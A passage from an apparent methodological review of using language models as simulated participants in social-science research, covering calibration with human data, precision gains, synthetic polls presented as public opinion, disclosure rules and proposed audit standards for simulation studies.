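It is less clear how much time the simulation saves. Most ideas in exploratory research are wrong, and real effects are often small, so a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads. In the early GPT-4 version of Cui and colleagues' replications, the model found a significant effect in about 91% of the cases where people showed one and about 72% of the cases where they didn't. If 10 of 100 possible designs would work on people, a model with those rates would select 9 of the 10 good designs and 64 of the 90 bad ones. Testing only the selected designs would raise the success rate from 10% to about 12%.

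Ranking designs by the size of their simulated effects should work better than selecting every design with a significant simulated effect, because GPT-4's predicted effects correlated well with real ones in survey experiments. Hullman and colleagues warn that such a ranking contains less information than it seems to. They propose that laboratories publish how they used a model to choose studies, together with the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust a ranking. Under this plan, low-ranked designs are never tested on people, so nobody finds out which of them would have worked. Testing a few of them, chosen at random, would fill this gap.

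The usual alternative is a small human pilot. Its results are noisy but, unlike a simulation's bias, the noise shrinks as the sample grows.

Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, also suggests using a model to test a planned analysis. Researchers can have the model generate artificial data under different assumptions about the size and variability of an effect, then check whether the analysis would detect it. The model doesn't need to resemble people for this use, because the researchers supply the assumptions.

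### Correcting the model with human answers

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating human subjects as the gold standard and the model's predictions as additional, possibly informative observations. They use prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions.

Suppose that $n$ people have played a game and that the model has predicted each person's choice from his or her description. The model has also made predictions for $N$ other people from the same population, who haven't played. The estimate of the average human choice is

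$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\,(\bar f_n-\bar f_N).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average of the real choices, $\bar f_n$ is the average prediction for the people who played, $\bar f_N$ is the average prediction for the others, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

Say that 100 people give 28 on average, that the model's predictions for them average 45, and that its predictions for a large sample average 44. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is

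$$28-0.5\times(45-44)=27.5.$$

The model predicts that these 100 people are slightly more generous than the population, so the method lowers their average a little. The model's predictions are 17 too high, but this error doesn't affect the estimate. If they were another 10 higher, the two predicted averages would be 55 and 54, and the difference between them would still be 1.

A mismatch between the model's average and the human average, which is the disagreement most comparisons report, is therefore harmless here. The model's usefulness depends on how well it predicts which people will give more. If it predicted 50 for every person, both averages of its predictions would be 50, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would be the human average.

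The best weight for a mean is

$$\lambda=\frac{N}{N+n}\times\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The second fraction is the slope from a regression of real choices on predicted ones. It would be 0.5 if people predicted to give 10 more than others actually give 5 more on average. When the predictions are useless, the slope is close to zero, so they have almost no effect on the estimate.

Related methods start from the model's answers instead of the human ones. Design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, takes the average prediction for the large sample and subtracts the average error among the people who played, which gives $44-(45-28)=27$. For a simple average, this is the same as setting $\lambda$ to 1. Another method learns how the error depends on a person's characteristics. In the example with women and men, it would use a human sample to estimate errors of about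 +3 and −3, then subtract them from the simulated answers, bringing the gap back from 11 to about 5.

All of these methods require the people and the personas to come from the same population, or weights that correct for the difference. If the 100 players were students and the large sample described adults in general, the one-point difference in predictions might reflect a real difference between students and other adults, and the estimate of 27.5 would then describe neither group.

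The model must also not have learned from the human answers that the researcher uses for the correction. If it had memorized them, its errors on those answers would be smaller than its errors for everyone else. This requirement is easier to meet than a ban on all leakage, because the training data may include descriptions of the dictator game as long as it doesn't include these 100 choices. Newly collected human answers meet the requirement even if the game is famous.

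Calibration also makes the choice of prompt less risky. Ludwig and colleagues point out that, after correction, the answers from any model and prompt estimate the same human quantity, so a poor prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Researchers could still try twenty prompts and report the corrected estimate they like best, but the estimates would differ only by sampling error. They can prevent even this selection by choosing the prompt in advance or with data from a separate set of people.

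Finally, the guarantee applies to reasonably large samples and to the average over many repetitions, not to any single estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its formulas became noticeably unreliable with fewer than 20 human answers.

### How much precision the model adds

The variance of an ordinary average of $n$ human answers is $\sigma^2/n$. With the best weight, the variance of the corrected estimate is

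$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real answers. Generating more predictions brings the last fraction closer to 1, but nothing beyond that. The gain then depends entirely on the correlation, and because the correlation enters as a square, weak predictions are worth very little:

| Correlation between predicted and real answers | What 100 people are worth with unlimited predictions |
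|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 people |
| 0.3 | 110 people |
| 0.5 | 133 people |
| 0.7 | 196 people |
| 0.9 | 526 people |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives the same relationship as a rule of thumb: a model that explains half of the variation in people's answers roughly halves the number of people a study needs.

Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the resulting estimate was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. If the formula for a mean applied to this study, that gain would imply a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Even an unlimited number of predictions would then have given only the precision of about 11,400 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues, who used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys,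 gained at most 14%.

These gains depend on how well a model predicts which people within an experiment will give high answers. Models are much worse at this than at predicting which experiments will have large effects, the ability measured by the 0.85 correlation between predicted and actual effects in survey experiments. If a model explained 4.4% of the variation in people's answers, as GPT-4.1 did with full survey records in one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, combining its answers with those of 100 people would give an estimate about as precise as one from 105 people alone.

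People's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. If 39% of the variation is noise, as Ahn and colleagues measured in another dataset, a perfect predictor could explain only the other 61%. With its help, 100 participants would provide about as much information as 256 would without it. Models can still improve a great deal, but they cannot make a handful of participants as informative as thousands.

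Larger gains are possible when the model labels texts, because trained readers mostly agree on the right label. Ludwig and colleagues drew samples of 5,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and gave their method human labels for 250 in each. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased and always more precise on average than estimates from the 250 labels alone. Researchers shouldn't expect the same from simulated players, because human players make different choices from one another, and the same person sometimes chooses differently.

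The method can also be used to estimate treatment effects. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) have the model predict each person's answer under both conditions. Both predictions contain the model's general errors about that person, so much of the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

They also calculate how to spend $5,000 if a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Without a model, they can survey 1,000 people, for a standard error of 0.060. The best mixed design has 970 people and predictions for another 7,500, which lowers the standard error to 0.043. This improvement is optimistic, because the artificial data behind the calculation have correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, well above what the study of moral dilemmas implies. Even with such good predictions, 97% of the budget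 in the best design goes to people.

### Why thousands of runs are not thousands of people

Separate runs of a model with the same prompt are independent draws, so the usual standard error correctly describes the uncertainty about the model's average answer to that prompt. It doesn't describe the uncertainty about people, because every run shares the model's bias.

If a researcher in the earlier example simulates 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and the answers have a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the standard error of the gap is 0.2 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.6 to 11.4. The true gap is 5, so the simulated estimate misses by 6 points. With 50 real women and 50 real men, whose answers have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 4, so the estimate would typically miss by about 4 points. Judged by typical error, the 10,000 runs are about as accurate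 as a sample of 44 people, and another million runs would not change that.

Simulated subjects that interact aren't even independent evidence about the model. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a Qwen3 model short briefs about how to divide a public budget and let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, the copies filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies given the same briefs but no conversation. The result was nearly identical for a second budget problem, and five other models shifted in the same direction on average.

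Conversation may not be the main cause of the shift. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But Zheng and colleagues' advice to count each interacting group as one observation doesn't depend on the questionnaire. One player's early defection can change what the rest of the group does, so the players' choices are related, as they are in human groups. If a researcher simulates 100 public-goods games, each with four players and ten rounds, the data contain 4,000 contributions but only 100 independent observations.

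### Whether the human data would be enough

One objection to calibration, which Hullman and colleagues raise, is that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's errors reliably might be just as happy using those answers alone.

The objection to substituting simulated answers for human ones is very strong, because the human data needed to justify the substitution would largely answer the research question. The objection is weaker for calibration, which doesn't use up any human answers. The same 100 people provide both the human average and the correction. If the model's predictions turn out to be worthless, they can be given a weight near zero, and the estimate will be roughly what the human answers alone would have produced. The researcher still has to decide whether the extra precision justifies the effort.

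Using simulated answers often saves little money. Suppose a study needs 430 people in each of two groups. A gain like the one in the study of moral dilemmas would reduce the total from 860 people to about 763. At $5 per person, that saves less than $500, before the cost of the predictions and the more complicated analysis. With a correlation of 0.7, the study would need only about 440 people in total, saving roughly $2,100. Savings grow when each participant is expensive, as in medical research, or when a study has many conditions and too little money to recruit enough people for all of them.

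Van Loon and Kanopka recommend a pilot study to measure the correlation before deciding whether to use simulated answers. Their example pilot has 100 people. If a pilot of that size finds a correlation of 0.35, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.51, and the gain with unlimited predictions anywhere from 3% to 35%. That is precise enough to rule out a very large gain, but not to establish whether a modest one is worth having.

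Researchers can't calibrate a model for people they can't recruit, such as voters from the past, because they have no human answers to correct it with. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers want to simulate these groups. Any such estimate is a substitution and depends on both of Ludwig and colleagues' conditions.

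## How do simulated results come to be treated as evidence about people?

The choices of simulated subjects are facts about a model, and they can be used to estimate what is true of people only under strict statistical conditions. But simulated results often become claims about people without meeting any of those conditions. This happens when a researcher words a claim loosely or skips a check, or when a journalist reports a simulated result as a finding about the public.

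### Wording in research papers

*Which humans* (2023), a critique of research that compares language models with people, criticizes researchers for writing about "humans" in general without any caution about which populations they mean. One of its examples is Horton's description of language models as "implicit computational models of humans". Horton and colleagues do say that simulated results need confirmation from real people, but others can easily quote the phrase without that advice.

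A title can also suggest more than the paper contains. The title of Cera Palatsi and colleagues' paper states that language models "replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments". Someone who reads only the title could easily think the paper has human results for its new games.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that many simulation papers claim more predictive ability than the models have. One reason is that researchers treat a match with past events as a prediction, although the model's training data may have included accounts of those events. Wu and colleagues also object to papers that use the models' explanations of their own decisions as evidence that a simulation is realistic. Such explanations can be very weak evidence, as GPT-4's was in the 11–20 game.

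Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. In most of them, researchers compared their results with human data in some way, but fewer than half explicitly checked how much behavior varied. Most of those who checked found that the simulated behavior varied less than people's. Researchers can therefore report a match with human behavior after comparing only averages.

### Validation in leading journals

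Loose wording would matter less if researchers always checked the model's output against something else. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined how often they do. They screened 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in five leading journals of political science, psychology and general social science. In 27 papers, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as whether a post is offensive, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. The search also covered three sociology journals, where no paper qualified.

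Desai and colleagues classed 38 of the 50 tasks as highly central to a paper's claims. Yet 6 papers included a total of 8 tasks with no reported validation, and 5 of those tasks supplied data for the main analysis. For 28 of the other 42 tasks, the papers reported only one kind of validation evidence, usually a comparison with an accepted measure such as human labels.

Some of those comparisons used very little human data. In one case, humans labeled only 50 of 68,000 posts. If a model labeled 45 of those 50 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. A category that makes up 2% of the posts would appear about once in a sample that small.

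Many papers also left out details that another researcher would need to repeat the measurement:

| What the researchers reported | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model they used | 26 | 48 |
| The prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Settings such as temperature | 11 | 26 |
| What they did with refusals and other unusable answers | 10 | 21 |
| How they turned the model's text into a number or category | 4 | 6 |

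The missing details can matter, as with the refusals in Bose's experiments. Definitions were often missing too. For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept with just a word or short phrase, which left the meaning of terms like "offensive" up to the model.

This is strong evidence that social scientists rely on model output without consistently checking it, but only indirect evidence about persona-conditioned models. In 47 of the 50 tasks, the model labeled or coded existing data. Only two papers simulated survey participants, and both appear to test the method itself: Argyle and colleagues' original paper on silicon sampling and a critique by Bisbee and colleagues. The sample also includes no economics journals. Validation could well be worse for simulations, because researchers can check a label by reading the text but need a real person to check a simulated answer. The PIMMUR audit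 provides more direct evidence because it covers 576 simulation studies.

### Simulated answers published as polls

A qualification can also disappear after publication. Axios, an American news site, reported in a story about maternal health policy that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. As The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) explains, the finding came from a computer simulation by the start-up Aaru, and no people were surveyed. Readers could learn this by following the links, but Axios didn't mention it in the story until it added an editor's note.

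50+1 (2026), a site that collects election polls, describes a release in which Aaru stated at the bottom that its survey was based on artificial agents and not on interviews with people. The Public Sentiment Institute put out a similar "poll" in the same week. 50+1 decided to leave such results out of its collection, which at least keeps them from being mixed with its polls of real voters.

Businesses can also buy simulated answers. One company that sells synthetic subjects for market research has a slogan that begins "User research without users" (Nautilus, *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?*, 2026). Political campaigns are another likely market. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his team have studied when political parties can use simulated focus groups (Karpas, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026).

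Inaccuracy makes these products more worrying. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that samples of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look almost universal. One would expect the second error from models that give the same answer nearly every time, as Jang and colleagues' personas often did.

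The results for elections are less one-sided. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated surveys with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated surveys and 6.4 for the polling averages. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in this result. Also, a single race that the simulation missed by about 20 points would be enough to produce the gap. The comparison gives no reason to prefer simulated polls, but it doesn't establish how much worse they are.

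### Disclosure rules

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, added rules on simulated answers in June 2026. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only people count as respondents, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Anyone who includes simulated answers in a study of public opinion must identify them, describe how they were generated and state how many responses came from people. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists the last two requirements among the changes. A company that combines 100 real answers with 9,900 simulated ones therefore can't present them as a sample of 10,000 people.

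The rule about words may do more good than the longer disclosures. Journalists can overlook a note at the bottom of a release, as the Axios case suggests, but they will usually repeat the label used in the release. The mistake would have been less likely if Aaru's simulation had been labeled differently.

The code doesn't require simulated answers to be accurate. Researchers must disclose at what step they validated the AI's output, but they may link to the provider's documentation or state that the information is unknown. Disclosure rules also can't stop someone who is willing to lie. Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that a polling firm admitted faking survey results in two prominent races and then called this a social experiment on misinformation.

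An AI task force commissioned by AAPOR published *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) a month before the new code. According to Dominic Ricottone's notes on the report, the task force thinks the riskiest use of synthetic data is replacing a survey with simulated answers. It found that simulated answers seem to reproduce the overall distribution of opinion but may not reproduce the relationships between opinions. Pew's later results cast doubt on whether they reproduce even the overall distribution.

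### The illusion of generality

Human experiments have mostly relied on people from rich Western countries, so simulation is attractive partly because a researcher can write a persona for anyone. Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that using models to stand in for everybody else could make this problem worse. They warn of "illusions of generalizability", in which researchers believe their findings apply more widely than they do.

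Their argument rests partly on what models learn from. An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), describes the hope that a model can represent every point of view, although it actually reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data. Researchers often can't check whose viewpoints are missing. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed what its GPT models were trained on (Crockett, 2026, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*).

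The argument also applies to how researchers check simulations against existing human data, which come mostly from simple tasks on a computer. A model can pass these checks without having been tested on the people or situations that the human studies left out. Suppose a researcher has a model play the dictator game as personas from 50 countries and gets almost the same result for each. This might mean that people are about equally generous everywhere, or just that the model ignores the country in the persona, in which case the researcher may have learned nothing about most of the countries.

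Human research has the same gaps, but they are visible because there is no number for a society that no researcher has visited. A model will produce a number for any society, so the gap is much easier to miss.

There is good evidence that models resemble some populations more than others. *Which humans?* found that models performed psychological tasks most like people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that they resembled a population less the further it was from these societies (a correlation of −0.70). Distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance, which is a lot, but too little to predict a model's error for a particular country. Pew's result for Republicans suggests that scarce training data can't be the whole explanation, since Republicans are a large group and write a good deal.

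### Pilots and people nobody can study

Most supporters of simulation don't propose replacing human participants. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, accepts their criticism of replacing participants with models but defends using models to make studies of diverse populations easier to run. As an example of the possible savings, Nautilus cites an exploratory project that cost $2,125 with simulated subjects and would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people.

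This reply is largely convincing for pilots and for ranking possible designs, because people still take part in the final study. Anthis and colleagues defend simulation on similar grounds. But researchers may still stop trying designs that a model can't simulate. The Nautilus essay describes a study from its writer's time in graduate school that tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions. Almost nothing was known then about how language guides eye movements, so a model would have had no relevant data to learn from.

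The reply also names three obstacles that simulation could help overcome: historical populations are inaccessible, studies across cultures are expensive, and some marginalized communities resist ordinary recruitment. In the last two cases, researchers can usually still recruit a few people and use their answers to correct the model. But they can't recruit people from the past, so for historical populations they can't meet the reply's own condition that models be paired with human validation.

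If nobody had ever run the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, a model that offered 40% when given Machiguenga personas would have looked successful, because 40% matches the average of the published experiments. Nobody would have known that the real figure was 26%.

Plausibility is also a poor guide when a study would be unethical to run on people. Zakazov and colleagues' agreeable personas behaved plausibly in a simulated Milgram experiment, and only the human data on personality showed that they were wrong.

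A robustness audit could still give researchers a reason to reject a simulation of people they can't reach, but passing it wouldn't show that the result is accurate. Training a model only on writing from the period being studied would make its answers less modern, but researchers would still have no human choices to compare them with. Such simulations can suggest what to look for in historical records, but they can't show how the people of the time would have played a game.

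### Measured and feared harm

Some of the harm to poorly represented groups is measurable. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open-source models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The models' ratings differed from people's by 1.5 to 2 times the study's baseline for variation within the human sample.

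These ratings show how the models describe the groups. A researcher who used the models to study prejudice would overestimate it. The ratings don't show how well a persona from one of these groups would match its members' responses, for example whether a persona of a transgender woman would divide money as transgender women do.

Crockett and Messeri fear that simulation will narrow research. No one has measured this effect directly yet, but there is a precedent. Messeri and Crockett note that when online studies became popular, social scientists began to rely more on questionnaires and less on observing behavior. Simulation could have a similar effect, since it also favors tasks that fit easily into text. But only two of the 27 papers in Desai and colleagues' sample simulated participants, so by September 2025 the practice had hardly reached the journals they sampled.

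The damage to decisions is even less certain. The Axios story presented a simulation to readers as public opinion, but there is no evidence that it changed a health policy. Measuring how often simulations lead to bad decisions would require companies and campaigns to record which decisions they based on simulated answers and what happened afterward, and they have little reason to publish the failures.

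## What standards have audits and replication studies proposed?

Readers can't tell from a label saying an answer is simulated whether to believe it. Researchers have proposed several standards for deciding that. These cover what to compare a simulation with, how to design it, which variations to run and what to publish. Only some come with evidence that following them changes results.

### Evidence that fits the claim

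*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people, or sometimes another language model, whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Larooij and Törnberg consider believability a useful first check but not evidence that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. When researchers measured the agents' writing directly, they often found it longer and more polite than people's.

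Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at a minimum, a study must compare its simulation with human data or an experimental benchmark registered in advance, on the outcome or mechanism the study is about. The result should also hold over several runs and, where feasible, some changes to important settings. A study of how recommendation algorithms affect social media therefore can't rely on how natural its simulated posts sound. Tests of internal consistency aren't enough either, because they show only that a simulation works as its builders intended. Larooij and Törnberg didn't rerun any of the 35 studies, so we don't know how many results would have changed under their standard.

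Wu and colleagues add that validation should depend on how much variety among agents the research question requires. Nearly identical agents may be enough to find out whether an equilibrium exists, but not to study how a group reaches it. They say researchers should report the variance alongside the average and, if the variance is too low, limit their claims to broad patterns in group behavior.

### Six principles for the design

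*The PIMMUR Principles* concentrates on design flaws that can produce a result by themselves. The name comes from the initials of its six principles. The last column gives the share of studies that passed, among those with enough information to judge:

| Principle | Requirement | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
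| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims of human likeness rest on human data, not just on a theoretical model | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies in 350 papers, 91.1% broke at least one principle and only 14 met all six. The rest left out details that the auditors needed to judge them on every principle.

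The 91.1% doesn't measure how many results are wrong, partly because the scoring rules are mechanical. Any simulation with a single round fails on memory, so a faithful copy of the one-shot dictator game can't meet all six principles. The profile rule is very lenient in comparison, since a study passes if its agents have any one of six kinds of attribute, even if they all behave identically.

The verdicts on minimal control are also uncertain because language models made them. Six models read each study's prompts, and the study failed if at least three found steering. GPT-5.6 passed 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. The models' average agreement with human judgments of 33 simulations was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often flagged personality traits that human experts accepted as a legitimate way to make agents differ.

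### Five redesigned experiments

To see whether the principles affect results, the auditors redesigned five published simulations. They chose simulations that had public code, were presented as resembling human behavior, and broke the principle of minimal control or the principle of unawareness.

In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt included an instruction for agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%. With reworded prompts, the drop was 16 points.

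The redesign of the social balance simulation cut the share of balanced groups from 61% to 34%. Agents in the new version often stayed friends with two others who were enemies, which the theory counts as unbalanced. But the original 61% may not have been evidence for the theory. If all relationships are mutual, five of the eight possible patterns among three people count as balanced, so deciding each relationship by coin toss would make 62.5% of groups balanced on average.

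In a version of the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible, and without this request the meaning drifted faster. The auditors found no significant difference between the redesigned chain and one told to be as inaccurate as possible, but a p-value of 0.079 is poor evidence that the two were the same.

In a study of herd behavior, researchers told an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question, then recorded whether it switched answers. In the redesign, the agent heard the other answers in a discussion. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original design. For example, if 40% of agents switched after a discussion, about 51% would switch after seeing the counts.

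The fifth simulation produced a social network in which a few agents had very many friends. In the original simulation, agents could see how many friends everybody had. The auditors hid these numbers and let agents get to know each other by talking, but the network had much the same shape.

The auditors write that published effects often vanish or reverse under their principles, but in their results the effects mostly weakened, and the last of the five survived. This is good evidence that the original designs produced part of the other four published results. It doesn't show how many of the other studies would change, because the auditors deliberately picked simulations with known violations, and none of the five was an economic game. A redesign can also change the task itself, as when a discussion replaces a list of counts.

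### Stronger audits for stronger claims

Ye and colleagues propose that the stronger a claim is, the stronger its robustness audit should be. Their taxonomy, TRAILS, lists 13 things a researcher might vary. Eight are design-level, including the model, the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and population size. The other five are representation-level: format, instruction order, wording, how earlier events are presented and the sequence of interactions. No study can test everything, so they recommend starting with whatever could most easily produce the claimed effect and trying several alternatives. A researcher should also use several model families before claiming anything about language models in general.

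According to Ye and colleagues, an exploratory claim needs only modest checks to show that it doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on the agents, their memory, the interaction, the environment and the measurements. Policy claims must meet the highest standard, since readers may take a simulated effect as a prediction. But Ye and colleagues don't say how many changes or models researchers should test for each kind of claim, so two researchers could easily disagree about whether an audit was strong enough.

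They also provide an audit card with five steps. The researcher states the claim, lists the planned changes and explains which of them correspond to meaningful social conditions. Before seeing any results, the researcher registers the plan and what would count as preserving the claim. The researcher then reports the size and uncertainty of each shift and finally chooses a verdict of robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

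Using the card changed what Ye and colleagues could claim from their own simulations. Stable cooperation in GPT-5.2 was implementation-sensitive, because the persona's layout could shift cooperation by 76 points. In their simulated social network, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side when the initial network had little clustering by opinion, and 54% when it had somewhat more. The claim that an echo chamber forms is scope-limited because it holds only for some starting networks.

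### Three tiers of evidence

Bin Tareaf's SILICA turns similar ideas into a pass-or-fail test for each claim. A claim reaches Tier 1 (exploratory) if it holds in the standard version for at least one model. For Tier 2 (robust), the effect must keep its direction in at least 80% of the tested versions, in at least three model families, and must not reverse when the payoffs stop rewarding it. Tier 3 (transferable) also requires an equivalence test against the human value, with a margin set in advance, and transcripts that fit the mechanism known from human experiments.

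After 9,115 runs, only the finding that groups settle on a shared name reached Tier 2, and none reached Tier 3. Seven models met the 80% rule for this finding. They came from three families, the minimum for Tier 2, but two of those families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from the same developer. Counting them as one would move the finding down to Tier 1. The finding missed Tier 3 because the models reached agreement 2 to 28 times faster than a standard naming-game program, so they may do so by a different process.

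Tier 1 is very easy to reach. The decline in public-goods contributions qualifies because one model showed it, even though ten others didn't. Bin Tareaf also added the tiers after posting his analysis plan, although the plan included the equivalence margins.

### Records that others can check

An audit is difficult to repeat if the original researchers didn't describe how their simulation worked. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends a standard format for describing agent-based models, which are simulations of many individual agents. It adds sections on the agents' memory and reasoning, their identity, the language models and settings, each call to a model, and validation. The section on calls includes the exact prompt, how the software inserts earlier events, how it turns a reply into an action, and what it does if that fails.

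In 28 published simulations, 77% of the items about building prompts and interpreting replies weren't fully specified, and no paper fully described its main model call. One person coded the items, so the percentage is approximate.

Downes and colleagues then rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a choice of two names. With the original prompt, which asks the model to predict a player's move as an outside observer, 35% of runs ended with everyone using one particular name. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs ended that way, and agreement took about 5 rounds instead of 16. Six other variations gave 30% to 55%, too close to the baseline to distinguish with 20 runs each. Researchers running persona studies make the same choice when they tell a model either to be a person or to predict what that person would do.

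The experiment shows that overlooking one instruction can decide a result. It doesn't show that the new format would prevent this mistake, since Flint Ashery and colleagues had already stated the instruction in their paper, and Downes and colleagues haven't yet tested whether researchers rebuild simulations more accurately from a completed form.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents HumanStudyProgram, a framework that turns the procedure of a human experiment into a program. The Show command presents information to participants, and the Ask command collects their answers. Ordinary code handles everything else, such as calculating payoffs. A language model drafts the program from the published paper, links each part to its source and flags missing or contradictory details for a researcher to resolve. Every run stores what the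 simulated subject was shown, its raw reply and the answer the software extracted.

Twelve social scientists tried the tool on studies they knew well, and all of them produced a working program. The tool flagged 98 issues, including a methods section that described a different response scale from the one used in the experiment. The researchers gave the programs a median rating of 6 out of 7 for how well they matched the original studies. Ratings are weaker evidence than a line-by-line comparison, but these researchers were in a good position to notice serious errors.

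### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Human data | Changes of prompt | Several models | Contamination check | Advance registration | Prompts and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larooij and Törnberg | Required, or a registered benchmark | Where feasible | Not required | Warning only | Only for some benchmarks | Not required |
| PIMMUR | Required for claims of human likeness | Not required | Not required | Recognition test | Not required | Not a principle, but the audit needs prompts |
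| TRAILS | Required for claims about people | Required | Required for general claims | None | Required by the audit card | Report of what was varied |
| SILICA, Tier 3 | Equivalence test | Required | At least three families | Altered payoffs | Margins only | Transcript check |
| ODD+LLM | Report any comparison | Report any test | Describe each model | None | Not required | Exact prompts |
| HumanStudyProgram | Required for claims about people | Optional | Optional | None | Not required | Stores both |

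A study can meet all six PIMMUR principles with one model and one version of the prompt. A study can also pass a TRAILS audit while every model repeats a published result. Each proposal can therefore miss an artifact that another would detect.

### Where the standards conflict

The profile principle requires agents with different traits, while minimal control forbids instructions that produce the result. In an economic game, giving agents a trait such as generosity can satisfy the first principle but violate the second. The auditors counted an instruction as steering if the simulation could run without it but the effect would probably disappear. They judged this by reading prompts because they couldn't rerun 576 studies, but someone with a single study can remove the trait and rerun the simulation. If the effect disappears, the study can support a claim only about generous people.

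Requiring that models not recognize the game conflicts with realism, because the most direct comparison with a human experiment uses the same instructions, and frontier models usually recognize those if the game is famous. A researcher can disguise the game, but the human players didn't see the disguise, so a mismatch between the model and human results could come from the new story. The auditors offer no way to suppress what a frontier model knows. It would be more practical to require a test of whether recognition changes behavior, for example with altered payoffs, than to require that no model recognize the game.

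The cutoffs are conventions too. Of the eight SILICA models that matched people's first-round contributions within a 10-point margin, only about four would have passed with the 5-point margin used for ultimatum offers. The right margin depends on the question. A 10-point error is acceptable when a researcher wants to know whether people contribute anything at all, but it is too large for studying a 5-point effect. Setting the margin in advance stops researchers from choosing one that produces a pass, but the margin may still be unsuitable for their question.

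### One public-goods study under all the standards

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people contribute for longer if they can see what each member of their group gave, instead of only the total. Four players with 20 points each play ten rounds. In the standard version, human contributions fall from about 50% to 15%.

The researcher would first state that this claim is about people and the effect of a rule, so the relevant outcome is the change over rounds. The researcher could vary the personas' age and occupation but would not mention generosity, and would run some groups without personas. Human contributions vary widely, so the researcher would report the spread between players as well as the average.

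The registered plan might include both versions of the game, six prompt layouts and three models from different developers, with 30 groups in each combination. That makes 1,080 groups and 43,200 decisions. The researcher could check for recall by adding a version in which each contributed point returns 1.2 points to every player instead of 0.4. Keeping a point earns only 1, so contributing always earns more. If contributions still decline, the model is probably repeating the familiar pattern or ignoring the payoffs. The published record would include the code, the exact prompts, every reply and the rule for handling replies that the software couldn't read.

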